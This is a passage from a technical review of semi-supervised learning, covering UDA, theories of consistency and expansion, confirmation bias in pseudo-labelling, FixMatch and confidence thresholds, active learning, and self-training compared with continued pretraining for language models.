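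With very few labels, a network can also memorize the labelled examples before it has learned much from the unlabelled ones. UDA can counter this by ignoring a labelled example whenever the network gives its correct class a probability above a ceiling, which rises during training. One test used a network without pretraining and 2,500 labelled restaurant and shop reviews, with five possible ratings. The best schedule for raising the ceiling lowered UDA's error from 50.81% to 41.35%. Training on the labels alone gave 50.80%, so the consistency loss made almost no difference in this test without the ceiling.

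### What UDA achieved, and how much came from pretraining

On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, UDA had an error of 5.43%. When Xie and colleagues trained the same type of network on all 50,000 labels, its error was 5.36% with ordinary crops and flips and 4.23% with RandAugment. Replacing crops and flips with RandAugment helped much more when labels were scarce, lowering UDA's error with 4,000 labels from 10.94% to 4.32%.

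The result with 250 labels also required many unlabelled images. When Xie and colleagues reduced them from 50,000 to 10,000, error rose from 5.43% to 23.17%. Even with 4,000 labels, error was 13.19% with only 5,000 unlabelled images.

On IMDb, UDA reached an error of 4.20% with 20 labelled reviews, slightly better than the best earlier result with all 25,000 labels, which was 4.32%. However, the starting model for this run was BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large body of text by filling in missing words. Xie and colleagues had also trained it further on unlabelled film reviews. They repeated the experiment with weaker starting models:

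| Starting model | Error with 20 labels | Error with 20 labels and UDA |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 43.27% | 25.23% |
| BERT, smaller version | 18.40% | 5.45% |
| BERT, larger version | 11.72% | 4.78% |
| Larger BERT, trained further on reviews | 6.50% | 4.20% |

Guessing would give about 50% error. Pretraining alone accounts for almost 37 of the 39 percentage points between the worst and best results in the table. Adding UDA removes another 2.3 points, about a third of the remaining errors. If UDA is added first, it removes 18 points and pretraining removes a further 21, so their gains overlap considerably. But no version without pretraining came close to 4.20%. The translation models also bring in outside knowledge, since they were trained on pairs of translated sentences, though not on any labelled reviews.

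### How far a label can spread

Xie and colleagues use a graph to explain the benefit of good augmentation. Every possible input is a node, and an edge connects two inputs if augmentation can turn one into the other. They assume that augmentation never changes the correct label, that it produces only inputs that could occur naturally, and that every step is reversible. The graph then divides into components, which are groups of nodes with a path between any two members. Each component contains only one class because augmentation preserves the label at every step along a path.

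If a model gives the same answer at both ends of every edge, it gives the same answer throughout each connected component, so one labelled example determines the answer for the whole component. Ordinary supervised training with augmentation carries the label only to direct neighbours. In an illustration with 15 nodes, four of them labelled, supervised training with strong augmentation determines the answer for nine nodes, while UDA with the same augmentation determines it for all 15. With weaker augmentation, which leaves the graph in more components, UDA determines it for only ten.

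A new input's label remains undetermined if its component contains no labelled example. Suppose component $i$ contains a fraction $P_i$ of all inputs. A new input falls into it with probability $P_i$, and $m$ randomly chosen labelled examples all miss it with probability $(1-P_i)^m$. Adding up the components gives

$$\Pr(\text{uncovered}) = \sum_i P_i\,(1-P_i)^m .$$

Suppose an augmentation connects inputs into two components of equal probability, and four labeled examples are drawn independently at random. The chance that a given component has no label is $0.5^4$, or 6.25%. With ten equal components, it is $0.9^4$, or about 65.6%, and reducing it to 6.25% or less would take 27 labels. An augmentation that connects more inputs of the same class leaves fewer components, so fewer labels are enough.

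The paper's proof wrongly treats equal components as the worst case. With four labels, components of 80% and 20% leave 8.3% uncovered, which is more than two equal components leave. The conclusion still holds because each term in the sum is smaller than $1/(m+1)$ whatever the value of $P_i$, so $k$ components leave less than $k/(m+1)$ uncovered. The number of labels needed for a given error therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of components.

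The argument's weakness is that it allows no exceptions. One paraphrase that drops a "not" connects a positive review to a negative one and merges their components. Perfect consistency would then force both classes to have the same answer. A translation model that samples words at random can also produce almost any sentence with some tiny probability, which would connect nearly all inputs. A theory of real augmentations has to allow a few wrong edges and measure how well the rest of the graph is connected.

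### When consistency provably corrects wrong pseudo-labels

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) consider a teacher that labels every input once, with some mistakes, and a student that learns from these pseudo-labels while keeping its answers consistent. They prove that the student can be more accurate than the teacher if the mislabelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

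For each input $x$, let $B(x)$ be the set of all its augmented versions and everything within a small distance of them. Two inputs are neighbours if these sets overlap, and $N(V)$ is the set of all neighbours of inputs in a set $V$. The central premise is expansion. If $P_i$ measures the share of class $i$ that a set contains, then every set $V$ with $P_i(V) \le a$ must satisfy

$$P_i\big(N(V)\big) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}.$$

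With $c = 6$, for example, the neighbours of any small group of cat pictures make up at least six times as large a share of all cat pictures as the group itself. The second premise, separation, is that the true label changes somewhere within $B(x)$ for at most a small fraction μ of inputs. This fraction corresponds to the wrong edges in the graph. The theorem also requires that the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class, and that any set whose share of a class is at most the teacher's worst class error expands by a factor of more than 3.

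The student minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency, which is the fraction of inputs for which its answer changes anywhere within $B(x)$. Its error then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Err}(\text{student}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(\text{teacher}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu ,$$

where $c$ is the expansion factor or, if that is smaller, 1 divided by the teacher's worst class error. If the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, $c$ is 6 and μ is zero, the student's error is at most 4%. A μ of 0.5% raises this to 5.2%. As $c$ approaches 3, the first term approaches the teacher's own error and the guarantee of improvement disappears.

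A numerical example shows why this works. Suppose the teacher mislabels 100 of 1,000 inputs in one class, and a perfectly consistent student repeats 30 of these mistakes. With $c = 6$, those 30 inputs have at least 180 neighbours in the class, counting themselves, and consistency makes the student wrong on all of them. At most 100 of the 180 are mislabelled, so the student contradicts at least 80 correct pseudo-labels. It also contradicts the 70 wrong pseudo-labels it did not repeat, for a total of at least 150 disagreements, while a student that was right about everything would have only 100.

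A student that repeats more than 20 of the mistakes therefore fits the pseudo-labels worse than one that corrects them. The same count limits new mistakes to 20, so the student makes at most 40 mistakes in 1,000.

The argument fails where the mistakes have few correctly labelled neighbours. If the teacher mislabels an entire isolated cluster, the student can copy the error and still be consistent. The theorem also assumes that pseudo-labels stay fixed, but UDA takes its targets from the model it is training, so the model's mistakes can affect later targets.

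Another difficulty is that expansion applies to all possible inputs, not to the training set, whose examples are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues tested the idea with an image generator. For typical misclassified images, they found correctly classified neighbours among the images it could produce, but the nearest of 100,000 training images were much further away. The student's consistency therefore has to generalize to inputs it has never processed.

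Consistency in the theorem also means giving the same answer everywhere within $B(x)$, including at the worst point, which is closer to virtual adversarial training than to agreement on a few random augmentations. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) relaxed this requirement in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their version, the student only needs to give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours, which for text could be fluent paraphrases. They also show how to check expansion on a finite sample.

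Their theory covers strong models that learn from the labels of weaker ones, and one example shows why the result depends on the student as well as the data. The teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only weighs individual words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing more. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences improves on the rule and also does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word.

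### Random words and missing unlabelled data

In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, Lowell, Howard and colleagues (2020) tested whether augmentation must preserve the correct answer and whether the gains come from the unlabelled data, as the theories suggest. They replaced back-translation with a method that swaps each word, with a probability of 30%, for a random word from the vocabulary. The resulting text is often ungrammatical and can easily lose a "not", but on three sets of reviews, including IMDb, with ten labels per class, the method did as well as back-translation or better.

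The length of the reviews may be one reason. An average IMDb review has 239 words, so about 167 remain unchanged, and a reviewer usually expresses an opinion more than once. Random replacement was less useful for labelling individual words, for instance as names of people or places, where swapping a name often changes the correct label. Lowell and colleagues got better results on two such tasks when they used BERT to find replacements that fitted the context.

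Back-translation hurt performance on a task that involved reading sentences from clinical trials and deciding whether a treatment had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. Compared with training on labels alone, it lowered the F1 score (out of 100) by 7.5 points, while random replacement raised it by 6. Lowell and colleagues suspect the cause was the translation models, which had not been trained on scientific text. If so, fluent paraphrases can be less valid than random replacements. A translation model may also distort a technical term in the same way every time, whereas random replacements differ on every pass, so their errors are more likely to cancel out.

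They then removed the unlabelled data and applied the consistency loss only to the few labelled examples. Depending on the dataset and the augmentation, this still gave between 20% and 48% of the full improvement on the review tasks. On IMDb with random replacement, the share was 22% when they started from ordinary BERT, but 74% when BERT had already trained on the unlabelled reviews. Much of UDA's gain from unlabelled text is therefore also available through pretraining. However, unlabelled data also made the results depend less on which examples had labels. On one set of shop reviews, the choice of labelled examples alone changed the accuracy of ordinary supervised training by up to 17.8 percentage points.

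### Stronger baselines and the wrong classes

Image researchers had already faced a similar objection. Oliver and colleagues pretrained their network on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, and then trained it on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Its error was 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for the best semi-supervised method they tested. After they removed 252 ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10, the error was 12.91%, which was still lower. A larger network with strong regularization reached 13.4% from the labels alone. Pretraining on ImageNet did not convincingly help on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, so the advantage depends on having a related dataset. UDA later reached 4.32% on CIFAR-10, far below all of these figures, so better baselines can't account for its success there.

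Another problem is that researchers often choose settings using labels that someone short of labels would not have. Papers on SVHN, for example, often trained on 1,000 labels but used about 7,000 more to compare settings. Oliver and colleagues calculated that measuring a method's error to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, could take nearly 20,000 labelled examples. Many of the methods they compared differed by about one point or less.

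The objection has become stronger with larger pretrained models. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* compared four semi-supervised methods with training on labels alone, on six datasets chosen because pretrained vision models did poorly on them. The comparison used only unlabelled data to choose settings. Training on only a few labels per class often matched the semi-supervised methods and sometimes beat them. Updating only a small part of the model improved both approaches by similar amounts. One suggested explanation is that noisy targets damage what the model learned in pretraining when training updates all of its parameters.

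Oliver and colleagues also measured the harm from unlabelled images of the wrong classes. They trained networks to recognize the six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, with 400 labels for each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of those four were among the six animals. When the mismatch was large enough, adding the unlabelled images gave worse results than leaving them out, although adjusting the settings for each case might have narrowed the gap.

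UDA filters unlabelled data that may include images outside the labelled classes. Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on the labelled data, applied it to a large outside collection, and kept the images it was most confident about in each class. With 1.3 million images chosen this way, UDA raised accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset from 78.43% to 79.05%. The filter works only if the classifier is less confident about images that belong to none of its classes.

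## Confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling

Filtering pseudo-labels by confidence assumes that a confident prediction is likely to be right. But training on a prediction raises the model's confidence in it, so a mistake can pass the filter simply because the model has already trained on it.

### What the term covers

In 2017, Tarvainen and Valpola used the term "confirmation bias" for a student that stops learning because its own targets outweigh the true labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) gave the definition that later papers usually cite, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They attribute the bias to training on incorrect predictions in later epochs, which makes the model more confident in them and more resistant to change. The bias begins when an error becomes a training target, so a model that is wrong because it has had too few labels does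 not yet have it.

Counting how often a model predicts each class can reveal collapse without any labels, but it can miss confirmation bias, which is a different failure. A model that mistakes a hundred cats for dogs and a hundred dogs for cats still predicts both classes the right number of times.

Random label noise is usually less harmful than a network's own errors. Laine and Aila's network could still learn with half its labels random because the correct label was still the most common one in each cluster. A network's own errors tend to fall on similar images and favour the same wrong class, so they can outnumber the correct labels in some part of the data. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) gives the example of a minority group on which a pretrained model does poorly. The model's pseudo-labels for that group are systematically wrong, and training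 on them can outweigh the group's few true labels. According to *DMT* (2020), errors accumulate more when a model produces new pseudo-labels throughout training than when it learns from a fixed set.

The name comes from psychology, where confirmation bias is people's tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what they already believe. *DualFete* (2025), a paper on medical images, draws on psychological research into this bias for remedies, such as lowering the model's confidence. The comparison is limited, because the network's errors come from correctly fitting wrong training targets rather than from misjudging evidence.

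### How training strengthens a guess

A small calculation shows how the bias grows. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and gives the wrong one a probability $p$ of 0.60. Its logit, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is the score behind this probability, here about 0.41. If the target gives the wrong class a probability of $q$, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to $z$ is $p - q$. A training step of size 1 on the logit is therefore

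$$z \leftarrow z + (q - p).$$

A hard pseudo-label sets the target $q$ to 1. The first step adds 0.40 to the logit, which raises $p$ from 0.60 to 0.69, and the second adds 0.31, which raises it to 0.75. If the target is the network's own unmodified prediction, $q = p$ and $p$ stays the same. Sharpening falls between the two. With the temperature of 0.4 that UDA used on CIFAR-10, a prediction of 0.60 becomes a target of 0.73.

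| Probability of the wrong class | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pseudo-label | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Sharpened soft label | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Unchanged soft label | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

During the ten steps with hard labels, the training loss falls from 0.51 to 0.09, so training appears to be going well, but the loss against the true label rises from 0.92 to 2.43. The error also becomes harder to undo. Before self-training, one step of the same size with the true label would bring the wrong class's probability below 0.5, but afterwards it takes three.

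A model already minimizes the loss on its own soft labels, so training on them may never change it. With hard labels, a linear classifier can reach the lowest possible loss by multiplying all its weights by a large number, which makes it more confident but leaves every prediction unchanged. Regularization, meaning any constraint that keeps a model from fitting its targets too closely, can prevent this. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proved more general versions of these results in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, and constructed a case in which self-training doubles a classifier's loss even though the data has not changed.

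Hardening is still useful if most of the pseudo-labels are correct. Kumar and colleagues trained a network on labelled digits that were almost upright, then had it label digits at gradually increasing angles, up to 60 degrees, and retrained it after each stage. With hard labels and regularization, it classified 83.8% of the most rotated digits correctly, compared with 44.1% with soft labels and 45.8% with hard labels but no regularization. Most of the pseudo-labels were still correct after each small rotation, so hardening them did more good than harm. Hardening would also have helped in the earlier calculation if the class at 0.60 had been the correct one.

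Soft labels preserve the difference between a narrow preference and near certainty, while a hard label is the same whether the predicted probability is 0.51 or 0.99. *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) recommends soft labels for this reason, to limit the accumulation of errors. Soft labels rarely match the student's current prediction exactly, since they often come from an earlier epoch or a different version of the image. Most methods that use them also encourage confident predictions, which brings back part of the risk of accumulating errors.

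### Measuring the bias and reducing it

Arazo and colleagues started with a method of this kind. It first trains the network on the labelled images alone for ten epochs. From then on, it stores the network's predictions during each epoch and uses them as soft pseudo-labels in the next. The loss also includes entropy minimization and a term that guards against collapse:

$$R_A = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log\frac{p_c}{\bar h_c},$$

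where $p_c$ is the expected share of class $c$ and $\bar h_c$ is the average probability the network gives it. With ten equally common classes, the term is zero if the averages are all 0.1, and about 1.85 if one class averages 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. It does nothing about the swapped cats and dogs.

To track the bias, they measured how certain the network was when it was wrong. For the $M_t$ images that it misclassified in epoch $t$, they calculated the average cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the $C$ classes and the prediction $h$:

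$$r_t = -\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{C}\log h_c(x_m).$$

For ten classes, an undecided prediction has the minimum score of 2.3, while a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others scores about 4.2. In naive pseudo-labelling, $r_t$, the average score of the wrong predictions, rose sharply during training. Calculating $r_t$ requires the true labels to identify the wrong predictions, so it is easy on a benchmark but impossible with real unlabelled data.

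Arazo and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was a method from *mixup* (2017), which trains a network on blends of two examples instead of single ones. For images $x_p$ and $x_q$ with labels $y_p$ and $y_q$, the blended example is

$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta)y_q,$$

where δ is a random number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.7, a cat and a truck produce an image in which a faint truck overlies the cat, and the target is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck.

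Mixup limits the growth in confidence. In the two-class calculation, a target of 0.7 stops raising the logit once $p$ reaches 0.7, while a hard label keeps raising it indefinitely. Mixup also encourages predictions to change gradually between training images, which makes it harder for the network to fit an isolated wrong pseudo-label. The network has to process the original images as well as the blends, because it needs pseudo-labels for the originals.

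The other remedy was to put at least 16 labelled images into every batch of 100. When only 500 CIFAR-10 images are labelled, a random batch contains about one of them. Fitting the pseudo-labels then counts for roughly 99 times as much as fitting the true labels, so the network receives little correct guidance early in training, when guidance matters most. With 16 labelled images per batch, that ratio falls to about 5 to 1.

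| Validation error | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

With 500 labels, the naive method had a higher test error than the 43.64% Arazo and colleagues got by training on the labelled images alone, although that baseline also used dropout and more augmentation. The first remedy lowered the error by 20 percentage points and the second by 17. Together they lowered it by 39, so they seem to address largely separate problems. With 4,000 labels, there was much less error to correct. Putting more labelled images in each batch did not always help. With 500 labels, a minimum of 64 per batch gave an error of 19.40%. Such batches repeat the same few images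 often and leave less room for unlabelled ones.

Certainty on wrong predictions explains only part of these results. With 500 labels, using both remedies instead of mixup alone lowered $r_t$ only slightly but cut the error by more than half. $r_t$ measures the network's confidence in its wrong predictions, not how many it makes.

The combination was also less dependable than the table suggests. The table's results come from a 13-layer network. With 500 labels, an 18-layer network had a similar error of 13.90%, but a 28-layer network had an error of 29.50%. Arazo and colleagues found that the 28-layer network had not learned the labelled images properly and had fitted wrong pseudo-labels instead. It had the fewest parameters of the three, so size does not explain the failure. Dropout of 10% reduced its error to 14.14%, and adding random colour changes reduced it further to 10.94%. With 30%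 dropout and no colour changes, the error was 30.56%. A user could not have chosen among these settings using the unlabelled data alone.

With light dropout and colour changes added, the 13-layer network reached a test error of 8.80% using 500 labels, compared with 27.45% for mean teacher. Arazo and colleagues concluded that pseudo-labelling alone could outperform consistency regularization, but their method contains a form of it. They turned augmentation and dropout off to compute the pseudo-labels and on for training, so the network was trained to make the same prediction for a distorted image as it had made for the clean one.

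### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, built a whole method around this difference between the two versions of an image. FixMatch has few parts, and it became the starting point for much of the later work. Each update takes 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images and proceeds as follows:

1. Apply weak augmentation, a random shift and usually a random flip, to the labelled images, and compute the cross-entropy with their true labels.
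2. Apply weak augmentation to each unlabelled image as well, and record the network's prediction $q$.
3. If the highest probability in $q$ is at least 0.95, make that class a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the image in this update.
4. Apply strong augmentation to the same unlabelled image, using a method such as RandAugment and then blanking out a square patch.
5. Compute the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the prediction on the strongly augmented image.
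6. Add the two losses and update the network.

For a batch $B$ of unlabelled images, the loss in step 5 is

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{u\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[\max_k q_k(u)\ge 0.95\big]\;H\big(\hat q(u),\,p_\theta(\mathcal{A}(u))\big),$$

where $\hat q(u)$ is the hard pseudo-label and $\mathcal{A}(u)$ is the strongly augmented image. The sum runs only over the images that pass the threshold, but the formula divides it by the size of the whole batch. Early in training few images pass, so the loss on unlabelled data starts small and grows by itself. Sohn and colleagues found that FixMatch needed no ramp-up, probably for this reason.

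They compared its design with those of earlier methods and reran most of those methods with the same network and code. Two of them, MixMatch and ReMixMatch, have not yet been described in this report. MixMatch averages the predictions on several weakly augmented copies of an image, sharpens the average and trains with mixup. ReMixMatch adds strong augmentation and adjusts the targets so that the network predicts each class about as often as that class occurs among the labels. The table shows the design comparison alongside the errors on CIFAR-10, starting with plain pseudo-labelling.

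| Method | Source of the target | Augmentation for target / prediction | Change to the target | Error, 250 labels | Error, 40 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | Current network | Same image for both | Hard label above a threshold | 49.78% | – |
| Π-model | Current network | Weak / weak | None | 54.26% | – |
| Temporal ensembling | Earlier predictions | Weak / weak | None | – | – |
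| Mean teacher | Averaged weights | Weak / weak | None | 32.32% | – |
| Virtual adversarial training | Current network | None / worst-case | None | 36.03% | – |
| MixMatch | Average of several predictions | Weak / weak | Sharpening | 11.05% | 47.54% |
| UDA | Current network | Weak / strong | Sharpening above a threshold | 8.82% | 29.05% |
| ReMixMatch | Current network | Weak / strong | Sharpening | 5.44% | 19.10% |
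| FixMatch | Current network | Weak / strong | Hard label above a threshold | 5.07% | 13.81% |

Pseudo-labelling and FixMatch both use hard labels and a threshold, but with 250 labels, pseudo-labelling had an error of 49.78% and FixMatch had an error of 5.07%. The main difference is that FixMatch trains on a strongly augmented version of the image. Training on only the labelled images with strong augmentation gave an error of 39.12%, so in this test plain pseudo-labelling was again worse than using no unlabelled images. FixMatch used the type of 28-layer network on which Arazo and colleagues' method had failed. With that network and 250 labels, their method still had an error of 24.81% after they added dropout and colour changes.

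Smaller differences in the table deserve less weight. UDA's error of 8.82% is well above the 5.43% that Xie and colleagues reported, so a gap of a few points can come from the implementation. It can also come from the random seed. When Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch five times on the same 40 labelled images with different seeds, the error ranged from 5.46% to 13.32%.

Strong augmentation changes training in two ways. First, the network is usually less confident on a distorted image than on the original, so the loss still provides a training signal after the original has become easy to classify. Second, the network has to fit each pseudo-label across a wide range of distorted images. Some of these will resemble distorted versions of correctly labelled neighbours, which makes it harder for the network to keep predicting a wrong label. Wei and colleagues proved that this kind of correction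 is possible for fixed pseudo-labels.

The image used to produce the pseudo-label and the version used for training each need the right strength of augmentation. When Sohn and colleagues trained on weakly augmented images instead of strongly augmented ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then gradually collapsed to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Training diverged early when the pseudo-labels came from strongly augmented images, and the network overfitted its pseudo-labels when they came from images with no augmentation.

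### What a confidence threshold lets through

The threshold keeps a network from training on its uncertain guesses. In the two-class calculation, a wrong prediction of 0.60 would no longer reinforce itself. A wrong prediction of 0.96, however, becomes a hard label and moves closer to 1. Sohn and colleagues varied the threshold with 250 labels on CIFAR-10 and recorded the state of the pseudo-labels at the end of training:

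| Threshold | Images that pass | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

A higher threshold gives cleaner pseudo-labels, but by the end of training even 0.95 excludes very few images. About 3.4% of all unlabelled images pass it with a wrong label. If the network's error on the unlabelled images is close to its test error of 4.84%, then roughly seven in ten of its mistakes on them pass. Raising the threshold to 0.99 removes more wrong labels but also discards more correct ones, and the test error is slightly higher.

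A threshold works best when confidence matches accuracy, for example when 95% of the predictions made with 0.95 confidence are right. Neural networks are often overconfident, and training on hard pseudo-labels raises their confidence further. According to *CoVar* (2026), wrong predictions can then be as confident as right ones, and training reinforces those that pass the threshold. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes thresholds as effective in practice but justified only by rules of thumb.

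Thresholds also discard useful images. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined FixMatch halfway through training on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels. For each image, the paper divided the distance from the centre of its true class by the distance from the nearest other class, both measured in the network's internal representation. This ratio averaged 0.57 for accepted images and 1.01 for rejected ones, so the rejected images tended to lie near the boundaries between classes, where the network most needs to learn.

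Simply accepting more pseudo-labels does not help. Jiang and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 in FlexMatch, a successor of FixMatch that adapts the threshold to each class. Accuracy rose only from 33.28% to 34.15% near the boundaries and fell slightly overall. The network also assigned lower probabilities to the true classes of the boundary images, a sign that it had become more confident in its mistakes.

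Their own method selects some of the rejected images and corrects their labels before training on them. A small additional network proposes the corrections. It learns from trial updates, which are rewarded if they improve the main network's predictions on the labelled images and on its most confident pseudo-labels. This reward is partly circular, because those pseudo-labels can be wrong. With 100 labels on CIFAR-100, the method lowered FlexMatch's error from 42.68% to 38.50%. Using the selected images with their original pseudo-labels was worse than leaving them out. The method lowered the average error in all 30 combinations of dataset and base method tested, but the mean reduction was only 1.5 percentage points, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

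The problem remains large when labels are scarce. In the same tests, with one label per class on CIFAR-100, FixMatch had an error rate of 53.19% even with a pretrained network. FreeMatch, which also adjusts its thresholds during training, had an error rate of 38.08%.

### Few labels and early mistakes

Pseudo-label accuracy can fall abruptly as labels become scarcer. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) trained FlexMatch on the two interlocking crescents with 2, 5, 10 or 20 labels per class. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 and 20 labels, but much less accurate with 2. The network made most of its corrections in the first 25 of 200 training iterations and changed few of its wrong pseudo-labels after that.

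One experiment tested whether the early period matters most by supplying extra pseudo-labels for five epochs, either at the start or after a quarter, half or three quarters of training. The extra labels came from grouping the points into clusters and giving each cluster the label of its labelled members. These labels helped most when supplied at the start. This fits the two-class calculation, in which an error is easiest to reverse before the network has trained on it.

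The choice of labelled images matters too. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labelled image per class, ten in total. When they chose the images at random, accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32%. They then chose images by how typical they were of their class, as ranked by networks trained earlier on all the labels. Median accuracy was 78% with the most typical images, 65% with those in the middle of the ranking, and 10% with outliers, which is no better than guessing. Because the ranking requires a fully labelled dataset, it can't be used to choose images when labels are scarce.

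Wen and colleagues found a way to choose images without labels. They first trained a network to produce similar internal representations for different augmented versions of the same image. They then divided these representations into clusters several times and asked for the labels of images near the centres of stable clusters. Spreading these labels through the clusters also provided pseudo-labels for the start of training. With ten labels on CIFAR-10, average accuracy over three runs was:

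| Labelled images | FlexMatch | FlexMatch with early pseudo-labels from clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.17% | 68.01% |
| Chosen from clusters | 76.65% | 82.95% |

Results with random images had a standard deviation of 13 to 16 percentage points, so the exact gains are uncertain. Results with chosen images varied less. The cluster labels were about 71% accurate, which was better than the network's own first guesses but worse than what it could reach later. Wen and colleagues dropped them after the early part of training because keeping them held the network back. With 40 labels, ordinary FlexMatch already reached about 95% on CIFAR-10, and their method did not improve on that.

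### Choosing which images to label

Active learning means choosing which examples to request true labels for. It usually runs in rounds, so each choice can reflect what the model has learned so far. In *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023), Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues tested active learning on three altered versions of MNIST. In one, half of the digit classes had only about a tenth of their usual images. In another, 95% of the images were ambiguous digits. In the third, near-copies of one style dominated each class, and other styles were rare.

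They started with 20 random labels and increased the number to 250 in several rounds. One strategy requested labels for the images on which the network's two most probable classes were closest. Another aimed for coverage, repeatedly choosing the image least similar to those already labelled. These are the average accuracies with 250 labels on the ordinary MNIST test set:

| Training method and choice of labels | Rare classes | Ambiguous digits | One dominant style |
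|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, random | 68.9% | 82.3% | 67.8% |
| Labels only, coverage | 79.2% | 83.8% | 87.6% |
| FixMatch, random | 69.0% | 71.3% | 85.1% |
| FixMatch, most uncertain | 90.1% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| FixMatch, coverage | 90.3% | 78.2% | 92.9% |

When some classes were rare and the images to label were chosen at random, FixMatch gained nothing from the unlabelled images. The pseudo-labels that passed its threshold favoured the common classes, and training on them made the imbalance worse. Choosing the same number of images to cover the data more evenly raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. A true label in a poorly covered region helps the network assign correct pseudo-labels to similar images. Labelling the images the network was least certain about worked almost as well with 250 labels. With only 50, it gave 38.3% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for random choice, because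 the uncertainty of a network that has learned very little is a poor guide to which labels it needs.

The dominant-style case counts as confirmation bias only under a broad definition. FixMatch's confident pseudo-labels were correct more often in this case than on ordinary MNIST, yet its test accuracy was lower. Training kept reinforcing what the network had already learned about the common style, and the rare styles had little influence. Checking the accepted pseudo-labels against true labels would not have revealed this problem.

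The ambiguous digits, whose classes overlap so much that they violate the cluster assumption, were the hardest case. With up to 200 labels, more than 40% of the pseudo-labels that passed the threshold were wrong. Requesting labels for uncertain images made FixMatch worse, because those images often had no clear answer. Choosing images for coverage helped, but FixMatch was still 5.6 percentage points less accurate than a network trained only on labelled images chosen the same way.

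## Agreement across prompts without any labels

All the image methods described so far train on at least a few true labels, which attach the right class names to the groups a network finds in the data and also prevent collapse. A pretrained language model can often assign the right class names without labels. For example, if a prompt contains a film review and asks whether it is positive or negative, the model can answer correctly without having trained on any labelled reviews, which is called zero-shot performance. Researchers could therefore drop the supervised loss and train on agreement alone, but this also removed the protection that labels gave against collapse.

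### Self-training or more pretraining

Pretraining needs no labels either, so a simple way to use a task's unlabelled texts is to continue pretraining on them. Shi, Tonolini and colleagues (2023) compared this with self-training in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*. Both approaches started from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. For continued pretraining, they trained it to fill in missing words in the task's texts, then fine-tuned it on the labelled ones. They tested five self-training methods, including virtual adversarial training, FixMatch and FlexMatch, with back-translation as the augmentation.

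The table shows their results with the smaller of two label counts. Each score is an F1 averaged over the classes, out of 100.

| Dataset and number of labels | Labels only | FixMatch | Best of the five self-training methods | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, 20 | 83.3 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| SST-2, short film review excerpts, 40 | 74.7 | 37.3 | 75.0 | 82.6 |
| News topics, 40 | 84.6 | 75.6 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
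| Amazon star ratings, 250 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 58.4 |
| Yahoo question topics, 500 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

Continued pretraining beat every self-training method on three of the five datasets. Self-training was far better on IMDb, where 20 labels gave about the same score as all 23,000 (93.9). But the best method differed between datasets, and a user with few labels could not have known which to choose.

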